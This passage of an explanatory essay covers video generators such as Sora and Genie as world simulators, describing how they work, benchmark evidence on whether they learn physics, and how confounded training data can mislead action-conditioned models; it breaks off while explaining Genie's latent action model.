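# Video generators as world simulators, and whether simulating a world amounts to planning

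## What do Sora and Genie do, and why are they called world simulators?

A video generator is a machine-learning model trained on a large collection of video to produce new video from a text description, an image or earlier frames. Sora, which OpenAI introduced in February 2024, turns a written prompt into a clip of up to a minute. Genie, a series of models that Google DeepMind began the same year, generates scenes as a person moves around in them. Both companies describe these systems as simulators of the world.

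If Sora and Genie are world simulators, that matters for more than film-making, because predicting what each possible action would lead to is a large part of choosing sensibly. A planner is a system that selects actions because of their predicted consequences for some objective, and a simulator could supply those predictions. The usual view is that a simulator doesn't plan anything until engineers add a search over candidate actions or a controller. Whether that view holds depends a good deal on what these models have learned and how they produce a video, so the mechanics come first.

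### From noise to a clip

OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) describes Sora but omits the details of the model and its implementation, though Sora works on the same principle as many other video generators.

One minute of raw video at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 24 frames a second takes about nine billion numbers to store, because each pixel of each frame has three colour values. OpenAI therefore trained a network to compress video, in both time and space, into a much smaller array of numbers called latents. The system generates latents, and a decoder network turns them back into pixels. To process the latents, the system cuts them into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short stretch of time. A transformer (the network design behind large language models) then processes the patches much as a language model processes pieces of words.

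The training task is to remove noise. The training program takes the latents of a real clip, $z_0$, mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into them, and gives the network the spoiled version together with the clip's caption $c$. The network has to predict the clean patches. In one common notation, the spoiled latents and the error that training reduces are

$$z_\tau = \alpha_\tau z_0 + \sigma_\tau \epsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_0 - f_\theta(z_\tau, \tau, c)\rVert^2$$

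where $\tau$ is the noise level, $\alpha_\tau$ and $\sigma_\tau$ fix how much of the clip and how much noise go into the mixture, and $f_\theta$ is the network with its adjustable weights $\theta$. When the noise is slight, the task amounts to retouching. When the noise is heavy, hardly anything of the clip is left, and the error is smallest if the network predicts the average of all the clips that could lie under that noise and fit that caption. It can only come close to this average if its weights have absorbed a great deal about how videos go: that a dropped cup moves downwards, say, or that a face stays the same face when the head turns. Any knowledge of the world that a video generator has got in this way, as a means to guessing clean patches.

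Captions matter too, because Sora learns from them how text relates to video. OpenAI trained a separate model to write highly descriptive captions for every video in the training set, and uses a GPT model to expand users' short prompts into longer ones.

To make a new clip of the size and length the user wants, the program fills a grid of patches with random noise, called the seed. The network then predicts the clean clip underneath. Its first prediction is blurry because it averages over very many possible clips, so the program moves only part of the way towards it, and the network predicts again from the slightly cleaner result. Each pass is called a denoising step. After a series of steps, often a few dozen, the noise is gone and the decoder produces the pixels. The model has in effect learned a probability distribution over videos, and the seed determines which one it produces, so the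 same prompt with a different seed gives a different clip.

### Whole clips and single frames

Sora denoises all the frames of a clip together. It treats time as one more dimension of the grid, so it can fill in earlier parts of a video from later ones. OpenAI demonstrated this with three videos that Sora had extended backwards from the same segment. The videos open differently but end the same way. A viewer can't affect what happens in a clip made this way, because the last frame already exists by the time the viewer sees the first.

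Genie generates frames in chronological order. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version as an autoregressive latent diffusion model, "autoregressive" meaning that each output becomes part of the input for the next. An autoencoder, which does the job of Sora's compression network and decoder, turns frames into latents. A transformer then takes the past latent frames and the user's current action and generates the next latent frame. During training, a causal mask stops the transformer from using anything later than the frame it is predicting. The researchers also used classifier-free guidance to strengthen the effect of the user's actions. In its standard form, the program computes one prediction with the condition (here the action) and another without it, then exaggerates the difference.

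Generating video fast enough for live interaction is difficult. The Genie 2 clips that Google DeepMind published came from the full model. A distilled version, smaller or quicker to run, could keep up with a player, with some loss of quality. In *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced a successor that runs in real time at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame. In that time the model has to take account of everything it has generated so far, which is a growing record. If the user walks back to a place after a minute, the model needs information from a minute earlier.

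The other difficulty is that errors accumulate. A slightly wrong frame goes back in as input, and the next frame builds on the mistake. For this reason, Parker-Holder and Fruchter regard frame-by-frame generation as generally harder than generating a whole video. Some other methods for making navigable scenes store an explicit three-dimensional model that the program can always return to. Genie 3 does not, so when the trees beside a building leave the picture and come back unchanged in one published example, the model has reconstructed them from its record of earlier frames.

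### The agent and its environment

Researchers describe this sort of interaction as a loop. At time $t$, an environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes everything about it that affects what happens next. An agent receives an observation $o_t$, which often captures only part of the state. For example, a camera image may show the front of a cupboard but not its contents. The agent then takes an action $a_t$. Its policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions. The state and action, perhaps along with chance, determine the next state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats. If the agent can observe the full state, this is called a Markov decision process. If it can't, this is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

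A world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, can stand in for the environment in this loop. Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey, spell out the correspondence. They divide a video generator into a world model $F$, which updates a hidden state, and a renderer $R$, which turns the state into a picture:

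$$S_{t+1} = F(S_t, I_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = R(S_{t+1})$$

Here $I_t$ is the input at that moment, such as an action, and $V_{t+1}$ is the next frame. The division is conceptual. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the state is implicit and the model is a single mapping from inputs to video. Under their definition, a world model responds to outside interventions without explicitly modelling the decisions behind them.

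It is now possible to state what separates Sora from Genie rather exactly. A text-to-video generator approximates the probability of a whole video given a prompt $c$:

$$p(o_1, \dots, o_T \mid c)$$

An action-conditioned simulator, which is a world model that takes an action as input, approximates the probability of the next observation given the history and the action:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

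The program can generate one predicted future, called a rollout, by repeatedly drawing an observation from this distribution, adding it to the history and supplying another action.

The two are related. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over whole videos implies a distribution over the next frame given the frames before it. What it lacks is a place to put the action. Somebody or something in the footage is usually acting, and a model without an action input has to average over what they might do:

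$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, c) = \sum_{a} p(a \mid o_{1:t}, c)\; p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a, c)$$

The first factor in the sum is a policy, roughly that of the people and animals in the training videos. Suppose a clip shows a car approaching a fork, and nine in ten drivers in the training data go left. A generator that has learned its data well will show a left turn about nine times in ten. This is a correct forecast of the footage, but a user who wants to see what would happen if this car went right can only ask for that in the prompt, and the generator may not follow the request.

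### What OpenAI claimed in 2024

OpenAI's researchers concluded that scaling up video generators is "a promising path" to general-purpose simulators of the physical world. On its launch page, *Sora*, OpenAI says the goal is to train models that help people solve problems requiring real-world interaction.

They based the claim on a handful of abilities that Sora showed in sample videos. As the virtual camera moves and rotates, people and objects move consistently through three-dimensional space. Things often, though not always, persist when they are hidden or leave the frame. Actions can leave lasting traces, such as a painter's strokes on a canvas or a man's bite marks in a burger. And if the prompt mentions the video game *Minecraft*, Sora controls the player "with a basic policy" while rendering the game's world. This last example closely fits the sum above, because Sora generated the player's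 choices and their results together, and the user had no separate control over the choices.

OpenAI said that it had not built notions of objects or three-dimensional space into Sora, and that the abilities were "purely phenomena of scale". As evidence, it showed videos made from the same seeds and inputs at successive points in training, which improved markedly as training used more computing power.

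This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. OpenAI called its evaluation qualitative. It showed selected clips and gave no success rates, so readers cannot tell how often the burger keeps its bite marks. The scaling comparison concerns how good the samples look, and a video may look better without showing more accurately what would have happened. OpenAI openly reported that Sora did not model shattering glass accurately, that eating did not always change the food, that objects appeared from nowhere, and that long clips lost coherence. The samples do support the modest claim that a model trained only to remove noise from video can learn some regularities of space and objects that nobody programmed. Finding out how much physics those regularities include would require measurements, which OpenAI did not provide.

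OpenAI was still pursuing its aim when it released Sora 2 in September 2025, with synchronized dialogue and sound effects. *Sora 2 is here* (2025) describes systems with advanced world simulation as critical for training AI that deeply understands the physical world. The same page now carries a notice that the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, dates the shutdown to March and attributes it to the computing power Sora consumed. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* gives a similar reason, reporting that OpenAI ended both the model and the app in a cull of server-intensive "side projects", and that it plans to bring Sora back. If these accounts are right, the shutdown is not evidence about how well Sora simulated the world.

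### Genie, from the first version to the fourth

Google DeepMind aimed for interaction from the start. According to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026), the first Genie, from early 2024, generated two-dimensional worlds and learned to do so from video without action labels.

In December 2024, Genie 2 extended Genie to three-dimensional worlds. A user supplied one image and then played with a keyboard and mouse. The worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, although most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. Parker-Holder and colleagues showed sets of videos that begin from the same frame and diverge because the player pressed different keys, as expected if the model conditions on the player's actions. In one of the outtakes they also published, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

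Genie 3 (August 2025) could create a world from a text prompt alone, at a resolution of 720p. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that its worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reached back about one minute. Users could also type in what the developers call promptable world events, such as a change of weather or a new character. To test Genie 3 as a training ground, the developers connected it to SIMA, an agent that Google DeepMind built for 3D virtual settings, and gave SIMA goals. The two worked in a loop in which SIMA sent navigation actions to pursue its goal and Genie 3, which was not given the goal, generated what came next in response to those actions.

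The developers listed several limits. An agent could directly perform only a narrow range of actions, not counting typed events, which the agent does not necessarily perform itself. Interactions among several independent agents were hard to model. The model did not reproduce real places with geographic accuracy, often produced legible text only if the prompt contained it, and supported sessions of minutes, not hours. Google opened the model to paying subscribers in the United States on January 29, 2026, through Project Genie, according to Wikipedia's *Genie (world model)*.

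Genie 4 followed on October 27, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes a system that starts from a text description or an image and takes further prompts for events, camera angles and sound while it runs. Gemini models interpret the prompts. The system generates audio along with the picture, including characters who speak to the user. Testers had it first, and on November 18 Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it.

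Accounts differ on how long Genie 4 can run. At launch, Gangwar's *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026) reported that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. The TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026) gives the same figure. Google DeepMind's page gives around a minute of continuous interaction. That figure is the one to use, because the page mentions the subscriber release and is therefore more recent than the launch reports. The "double" probably refers to Project Genie's earlier 60-second limit for Genie 3. Google has since raised that limit to three minutes, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026), so Genie 3 can currently run longer than Genie 4.

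Many of the listed limits carry over from Genie 3: interactions among several agents, real-world locations, legible text and duration. Google DeepMind no longer lists the narrow range of actions, but it has added audio accuracy and, first on the list, coherence. Visual details and object permanence can drift, and the drift becomes more noticeable as a simulation runs on, after several complex edits, or when the user moves around the scene. In 2024, OpenAI had cited object permanence as one sign that video models were becoming simulators.

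## Do video generators learn physics?

OpenAI's samples from 2024 left open how much physics Sora had learned, partly because "learning physics" can mean at least three things. In a video of someone throwing a ball across a room, a generator may make the ball fly in an arc that looks right to viewers. It may make the ball land where a real one would have, provided its training videos include many similar throws. Or it may have learned a rule, in which case it will also get the landing point right for a throw faster than any in its training data, or for a throw on the Moon.

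Plausibility is easy to test, since people can watch a clip and say whether it looks possible. Testing accuracy requires a reference, such as a film of the real event or the output of a physics simulator, and a way to measure how far the generated video departs from it. *IMPACT* (2026), which presents a method for generating collisions, reports both ratings of how plausible the videos look and errors in position and velocity against a simulation. To test whether a model has learned a rule, researchers also have to know what the training data contained so they can tell which test cases are unfamiliar. Outsiders rarely know this about a commercial model.

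### Simulated balls

Researchers can avoid that problem by making the training data themselves. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch on simulated videos of moving balls. The generators followed Sora's general design, with a compression network and a transformer that learned to remove noise. The researchers kept the compression network fixed and checked that it reproduced the videos accurately, so any wrong motion had to come from the transformer.

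There were three kinds of film: one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without loss of energy, and a ball that starts off horizontally and falls under gravity. The training sets held 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million films, and the main models had between 22 million and 310 million adjustable weights. In each test the model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast the balls are moving, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. A program then located the balls in the output, calculated their velocities and averaged the error:

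$$e = \frac{1}{N|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\left|v^i_t-\hat v^i_t\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of balls, $T$ is the set of usable frames, $v^i_t$ is the velocity of ball $i$ in the generated video and $\hat v^i_t$ is its true velocity in the simulator. The program's error on the simulator's own constant-speed videos was 0.010, which is about the best any model could do.

Kang and colleagues tested video generators on films of balls moving at constant speed, which follow one of the simplest laws of physics, that a ball left alone keeps its velocity. On new films with sizes and speeds from the training range, the smallest model with the smallest training set had an error of 0.022. The 310-million-weight model trained on 3 million films had an error of 0.012, which is close to perfect. When the balls' size or speed lay outside the training range, the large model's error rose to 0.427,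 about 36 times as high. More data and larger models didn't help. A mid-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 to 3 million films, and a model with 456 million weights did no better than the 310-million one.

Further experiments suggest that the models had instead learned to reproduce whichever training film came closest, which Kang and colleagues call case-based behaviour. In one experiment, the training balls moved either slowly (1.0 to 1.25 in the simulator's units) or fast (3.75 to 4.0). When a test ball entered at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to drift towards one of the training speeds. In another, the training balls were all fast, but half the films were mirrored so that balls moved in both directions. Given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes made it turn round and move left, which no law of motion would produce.

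Kang and colleagues tested attributes in pairs to find out which counted most in determining what was "closest". They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a red square. Immediately after those frames, the square turned into a ball. Blue balls likewise turned into squares. Colour outweighed shape in all 1,400 tests, and it outweighed size in all 202 tests of that pair. The full order, from most to least important, was colour, size, velocity and shape. The researchers suggest that this may be why video generators so often fail to keep an object's shape constant.

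The models did much better when the unfamiliar cases lay between familiar ones. Narrowing the gap in the training speeds, or adding back a few speeds from its middle, made their predictions mostly correct. For collisions, errors were small when training examples surrounded the pair of velocities, and large outside that region.

The models could also generate mostly plausible clips of new combinations of objects after training on enough other combinations. The researchers tested this with PHYRE, a two-dimensional simulator in which balls, bars and jars fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which makes 70 possible combinations, and the researchers kept ten of them out of training. When the largest model had trained on 6 combinations, human evaluators judged 67% of its clips of the ten unseen combinations physically abnormal. This fell to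 18% with 30 training combinations and 10% with 60. A smaller model trained on all 60 produced abnormal clips 24% of the time. Kang and colleagues attributed the improvement from more combinations to variety, but the total number of training videos also grew tenfold, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity.

These failures don't necessarily carry over to commercial generators. A model trained only on balls moving within a narrow range of speeds has no evidence about what happens outside that range, and many different rules would fit its data equally well. A generator trained on a large, varied collection of footage will more often handle cases that lie between its training examples. Still, the study shows that near-perfect prediction in familiar situations doesn't prove a model has learned the law behind them.

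### Filmed experiments

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that measures how accurately video generators predict real physical events. The researchers filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism, each twice with three cameras, for a total of 396 eight-second clips. A generator receives either the first three seconds of a clip or just the frame at the three-second mark, usually with a description of the scene, and has to produce the next five seconds.

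To score the result, a program marks every pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next, in both the real and the generated video. It then divides the area where both show movement by the area where either does:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

One version of this measure ignores time and tests only where things moved. Another compares the videos frame by frame, and a third, weighted version accounts for how much movement there was at each place. A fourth metric compares the pixel values directly. The researchers combined the four into one score and scaled it by comparing the two takes of each experiment, since even a real repeat never matches exactly. A generator that matched the first take as closely as the second take does would score 100.

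The best model in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet with three seconds of video as input, scored 29.5. Sora, given only a single frame, scored lowest, at 10.0. Yet Sora's clips looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, a real and a generated clip side by side, it identified Sora's clip only 55.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For one version of Google's Lumiere, the figure was 86.9%.

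The researchers concluded that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated, because they found no significant correlation between the two. Their data don't support so strong a conclusion, since with eight model versions a correlation has to be larger than about 0.7 to reach significance. Sora's case does show that a generator can produce realistic video without understanding physics. Another example is a clip from Runway Gen 3 in which every frame looks fine by itself. Someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water, and as the flame touches the water, a candle appears from nowhere and the match lights it.

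Motamed and colleagues chose unusual scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating common patterns. But they had no access to the training data, so Physics-IQ is better evidence of how accurate a model's predictions are than of whether it has learned physical rules. It is also a strict test of accuracy. Sora often cut to another view or moved the camera even though the prompt ruled this out, and the researchers expected its score to improve substantially if a later version kept the camera still.

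### Human ratings

*VideoPhy-2* (Bansal, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested plausibility instead. A language model wrote 3,940 prompts describing 197 actions, such as playing tennis or bending an object until it breaks, and the researchers tested seven generators on 590 of the prompts. Three people scored each clip from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the prompt. In a separate task, raters who did not see the prompt scored how well the clip obeyed physical common sense. A clip passed if it scored at least 4 on both.

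Wan2.1-14B, an open model, did best, passing 32.6% of the time overall and 21.9% of the time on 60 especially difficult actions, such as backflips and discus throws. Sora passed 23.3% of the time overall, but the researchers tested it on only 60 clips, so its true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Ratings of physical common sense barely correlated with automatic measures of how attractive a clip was (0.09) or how good its motion was (0.002). Because these correlations come from many individual clips, they are stronger evidence than Physics-IQ's comparison of eight models that visual quality and physical accuracy are separate.

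A low pass rate is hard to interpret by itself, since a clip can obey every law of physics and still fail because it doesn't match the prompt. The results for particular laws are more informative. For each clip, a language model proposed physical rules that should hold, such as a tennis ball following a curved path, and raters marked whether the clip broke them. Clips broke about 40% of the rules that depended on conservation of mass or momentum, and less than 20% of those about reflection or buoyancy.

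Text prompts create another problem for these tests. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt mentions a falling apple, it is unclear whether the apple falls because the model has captured the dynamics of the scene or because the prompt described the fall. Bansal and colleagues' prompts often describe outcomes as well as actions. In one, a clay pot falls, breaks and comes to rest. Physics-IQ is less affected by this problem because its descriptions leave out what happens next.

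### Scores in 2026

Video generators have improved on Physics-IQ, though it is hard to say by how much. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a family of world models, reports that the largest model scored 43.8 when given a single frame and 59.7 when given three seconds of video. The best comparable results in Motamed and colleagues' original test were 22.8 and 29.5, so scores roughly doubled in a year and a half.

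The benchmark itself had faults, however. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, went through the 198 clips that serve as references. They found unclear prompts for 69 of them, some factually wrong and others missing information that nobody could do without. One prompt had a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but gave no hint of its speed, which a single frame can't show either. In 59 clips, something moved that had nothing to do with the experiment. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movements from the scoring and gave every clip equal weight with a new formula:

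$$s=\frac{m_1+m_2+m_3+p}{4},\qquad m_i=\min\left(1,\frac{g_i}{t_i}\right),\qquad p=\min\left(1,\frac{t_{\text{err}}}{g_{\text{err}}}\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is how well the generated video matches the first take on the $i$-th of the three measures of movement, and $t_i$ is how well the real second take matches it. The pixel errors of the generated video and the second take are $g_{\text{err}}$ and $t_{\text{err}}$, and their ratio is inverted because a smaller error is better.

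With these corrections, six generators scored between 25.3 (P-Video) and 34.8 (Grok Imagine Video). Wan 2.2 came first under the original evaluation but third under the new one.

Their results for Sora 2 show the risk of reading too much into a single score. Sora 2 scored 42.8 on the original test in October 2025, shortly after its release, but only 12.7 with the same prompts in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop with a run from December 2025 but did not establish its cause. Camera movement probably accounts for part of it, because the rewritten prompts, which describe a fixed camera in detail, greatly reduced unwanted camera movement and raised the April score to 25.3.

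| Model | Date | Input | Original Physics-IQ score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | January 2025 | one frame | 10.0 | Motamed and colleagues |
| Runway Gen 3 | January 2025 | one frame | 22.8 | Motamed and colleagues |
| VideoPoet | January 2025 | three seconds | 29.5 | Motamed and colleagues |
| Sora 2 | October 2025 | one frame | 42.8 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Sora 2 | April 2026 | one frame | 12.7 | Rädsch and colleagues |
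| Sora 2, rewritten prompts | April 2026 | one frame | 25.3 | Rädsch and colleagues |
| Cosmos3-Super | June 2026 | one frame | 43.8 | *Cosmos 3* |
| Cosmos3-Super | June 2026 | three seconds | 59.7 | *Cosmos 3* |

The highest scores should be discounted somewhat because developers now target Physics-IQ, and Rädsch and colleagues cite methods that optimize for it directly. Still, an increase from 29.5 to 59.7 is too large to dismiss.

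Some of the gain comes from giving models more input. Cosmos 3 scored about 16 points higher when given three seconds of motion. *PhysRVG* (2026), which trained a generator with rewards for accurate rigid-body motion, also found that models do better with a clip than with an image. In the same paper, competing generators still made dominoes pass through each other, changed the colour of a glass ball and added a person to a scene that had none.

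Broader tests of reasoning about events give similar results. WorldReasonBench checks whether a video reaches the right end state in a plausible way. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark confirms AI video generators look stunning but still can't reason*, commercial systems such as Seedance 2.0 and Veo 3.1-Fast led open models by a wide margin, but all of them had trouble with logic. Tests for rules are less developed. *CompAdapt* (2026) uses 34 controlled scenarios from outside the training distribution and three real videos, including free fall on the Moon.

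### Surprise at the impossible

Some of the best evidence that a model can learn physics from video alone comes from V-JEPA, a Meta model that doesn't generate video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. During training, V-JEPA receives a video with parts masked out and predicts an abstract description of what is missing, which another component of the same system has learned to produce. Because it doesn't have to predict the pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves.

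Garrido and colleagues borrowed a method from developmental psychology. Infants tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, and psychologists use this to find out what infants expect. Instead of looking time, the researchers measured V-JEPA's prediction error, which is the distance between its predicted description of the next frames and the description of the actual frames. They showed it pairs of videos that were alike except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. V-JEPA counted as correct if its error was larger for the impossible video.

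The model was correct on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys test set, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers had not trained it for the task. A version trained on 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys.

The results varied widely between physical concepts. On IntPhys, a set of smaller V-JEPA models averaged 86% on object permanence, against 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, they averaged 98% on whether an unsupported object should fall. But they did not do significantly better than untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that one solid object can't pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to track precise contact. The figures are somewhat inflated, because for each concept the researchers used whichever length of preceding video gave the best result.

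This result undercuts the claim that physics has to be built in or learned by handling objects, at least for simple expectations such as object permanence. It is less encouraging for video generators, because VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts missing pixels, scored close to chance on the same tests. But VideoMAEv2 isn't a diffusion model like Sora, and Garrido and colleagues say their results don't rule out intuitive physics in models that predict pixels. Telling which of two videos is impossible is also much easier than producing a physically correct one.

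The two abilities can work together. In the Cosmos 3 tests, the developers also had the model generate several continuations and used a separate latent world model to pick the most physically plausible one. This raised the score from 43.8 to 48.9 with one frame as input, and from 59.7 to 63.4 with a clip. The generator could evidently produce better continuations than it usually did.

### Building mechanics in

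Other researchers no longer rely on physics to emerge on its own, though they are still a minority. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) classified 200 papers on world models and found that physics-engine capability was a main contribution in 17% of them.

In *SCENARIO* (2026), a conventional physics simulator calculates how the objects will move and the generator draws a video that follows those paths, so the generator doesn't need to have learned any mechanics. Someone has to supply the objects' shapes and physical parameters, and the method so far covers only rigid bodies filmed by a fixed camera. *PhyCo* (2026) instead trains a generator on simulations to teach it how motion depends on properties such as friction and bounciness. The training scenes were simple, such as blocks sliding across flat surfaces, but the paper includes examples in which the effects carry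 over to more complicated objects and surfaces.

Xiao and Ghaffari (2026), in *LaWM*, went further and made mechanics the only way for their model to get from one moment to the next. Their system tracks one object in a real video and reduces it to five numbers, $q$, which describe its position, orientation, size and shape. From the first few frames, a network infers the object's Lagrangian (its kinetic energy minus its potential energy) and the friction acting on it. The next state $q_{k+1}$ is then whatever solves this equation:

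$$D_2L_d(q_{k-1},q_k)+D_1L_d(q_k,q_{k+1})+hF_k=0$$

$L_d$ is the Lagrangian over one time step of length $h$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are its derivatives with respect to the first and second state, and $F_k$ stands for friction and outside forces. In words, the object leaves a state with the momentum it arrived with, plus the push from those forces. The network learns the energies and forces from data, but it can't learn a friction that adds energy.

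On real videos of twelve kinds of motion, LaWM's error was 40% lower than that of the strongest alternative, and the share of rollouts that diverged fell from 16.2% to 5.7%. Most of this gain came from better tracking rather than from LaWM's built-in physics. When Xiao and Ghaffari gave the same tracked coordinates to ordinary networks with no built-in mechanics, those networks were just as accurate. Over longer rollouts, the ordinary networks could do better, depending on the training method. But the mechanical models had lower average errors on kinds of motion absent from training, where a physical rule should help.

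That pattern fits what Kang and colleagues found with simulated balls. In familiar situations, a flexible network trained on enough data can match a physical law's predictions without containing the law, so building the law in adds little accuracy.

### Does one broken law mean no physics?

A single impossible clip shows that a video generator does not always obey a physical law. People often conclude from such clips that generators have learned no physics at all, but that would be true only if they predicted physical events no better than a model without any physical regularities, and the evidence is against that. Kang and colleagues' models predicted familiar motion almost perfectly and handled most new combinations of objects. Even for conservation of momentum, the clips in VideoPhy-2 followed more of the listed rules than they broke, though some of those rules may be easy to follow.

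A clip may also be bad for reasons that have little to do with physics. In an example from Rädsch and colleagues, Wan 2.2 had to continue a scene of a rubber duck sitting on a table. With the original prompt, a hand appeared and touched the duck, which lowers the score but breaks no law of nature. When a new prompt specified that the scene contained only what the prompt described, nothing touched the duck.

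A more careful sceptical view is that generators learn patterns that go along with physics, but not physics itself. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that they capture statistical regularities, such as that objects usually fall, without enforcing laws as hard constraints. Wang and colleagues add that a generator samples from a distribution of likely videos, whereas a simulator solves equations. Both descriptions are correct, but sampling and solving can give the same result. If the first frames of a scene determine what follows, a perfectly learned distribution assigns all its probability to the outcome that the equations give. The two methods diverge in situations the training data don't cover. Whether a planner could tolerate this depends on which situations it has to consider, and on whether the model also predicts the effects of actions correctly.

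How much a failure shows about a video generator depends on what else is known, such as the model's training data and how often it fails. Kang and colleagues knew exactly what their model had trained on. When it made a slow ball reverse direction, copying from the nearest training example could explain the error, but inertia could not. Bansal and colleagues have a clip from Wan2.1 in which a rock speeds up as it rolls uphill. Nobody outside the company that made Wan2.1 knows what footage it was trained on, and a model that gets gravity right in most of its clips could still have produced this one.

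## Do they learn what an action will cause?

Kang and colleagues' videos of simulated balls involved no choices, but in most real footage people choose their actions based on what they can see, which may be more than the camera captures. A model can therefore learn exactly what usually follows an action and still be wrong about what the action would cause. This problem is separate from any violation of physical law.

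### Braking and crashing

Suppose a model learns from dashboard videos, together with a log of when each driver braked. In 10% of the drives there is an obstacle that the driver sees and the camera doesn't. Drivers brake in 90% of those cases and in 5% of the others. With an obstacle, a crash follows 20% of the time after braking and 90% of the time without it. Without an obstacle, nobody crashes. In 10,000 drives, that gives:

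| | Drives | Braked | Crashed after braking | Didn't brake | Crashed without braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
| No obstacle | 9,000 | 450 | 0 | 8,550 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,350 | 180 | 8,650 | 90 |

If everyone braked instead of no one, crashes would fall from 9% of all drives to 2% (20% of the 1,000 drives with an obstacle). Yet braking looks dangerous in the recordings, where 13.3% of drives with braking end in a crash (180 of 1,350), compared with only 1.0% of drives without it (90 of 8,650).

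Let $a$ be the action, $y$ the outcome and $u$ the hidden factor, here the obstacle. The two pairs of percentages come from two different formulas:

$$p(y\mid a)=\sum_u p(u\mid a)\,p(y\mid a,u),\qquad p(y\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_u p(u)\,p(y\mid a,u)$$

The left-hand formula gives the observational probability, which describes what happens in cases where people took the action. The right-hand one gives the interventional probability, where $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that someone imposes the action whatever the circumstances. The formulas differ only in how much weight they give the obstacle. The observational weight is two thirds, the share of braking drivers who had an obstacle in front of them. Making a driver brake doesn't make an obstacle more likely, so the interventional weight stays at 10%. Statisticians call a factor like the obstacle, which influences both the action and the outcome,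 a confounder.

An action-conditioned simulator that learned these recordings perfectly would reproduce the left-hand formula. When a user pressed the brake, an obstacle would appear in two thirds of the rollouts, as though braking had caused it to appear. A planner that relied on those rollouts to avoid crashes would never brake, and it would crash in 9% of drives, compared with 2.7% for the drivers in the recordings.

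The point is well known in research on causality. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that learned world models estimate the observational distribution. *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (2020) connects the discrepancy to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across a whole population reverses when the population is split into groups. According to *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026), the error can also spread through a system of connected modules, because a biased prediction about one module becomes an input to predictions about the others.

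An analyst could apply the right-hand formula if the camera captured the obstacle or if there were a separate record of obstacles. Collecting drives in which a coin toss decides whether the driver brakes would also help. More footage of the same drivers wouldn't, since the percentages above are already exact. In practice, the seriousness of the problem depends on the data. A recording of a video game usually shows the same screen the player saw, so hidden factors are less likely. Someone steering a robot arm from across the room may notice things that the robot's cameras miss.

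### Controls inferred from unlabelled video

Most video comes with no log of actions. It shows what happened but often not which action caused it (*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, 2026). The first Genie model learned a set of controls from the video itself. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (*Genie*, 2024) trained it on 30,000 hours of video of people playing two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons they pressed.

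The controls come from a separate network called a latent action model. During training, its encoder $E$ receives all the frames up to now and also the next frame, and it outputs a summary of what changes between them. The program then replaces this summary with the closest of eight learned codes, an operation written $Q$ below. A decoder $D$ receives the earlier frames and the codes, but not the next frame, which it has to predict:

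$$z_t = Q\big(E(x_1,\dots,x_{t+1})\big),\qquad \hat{x}_{t+1}=D(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,z_1,\dots,z_t)$$

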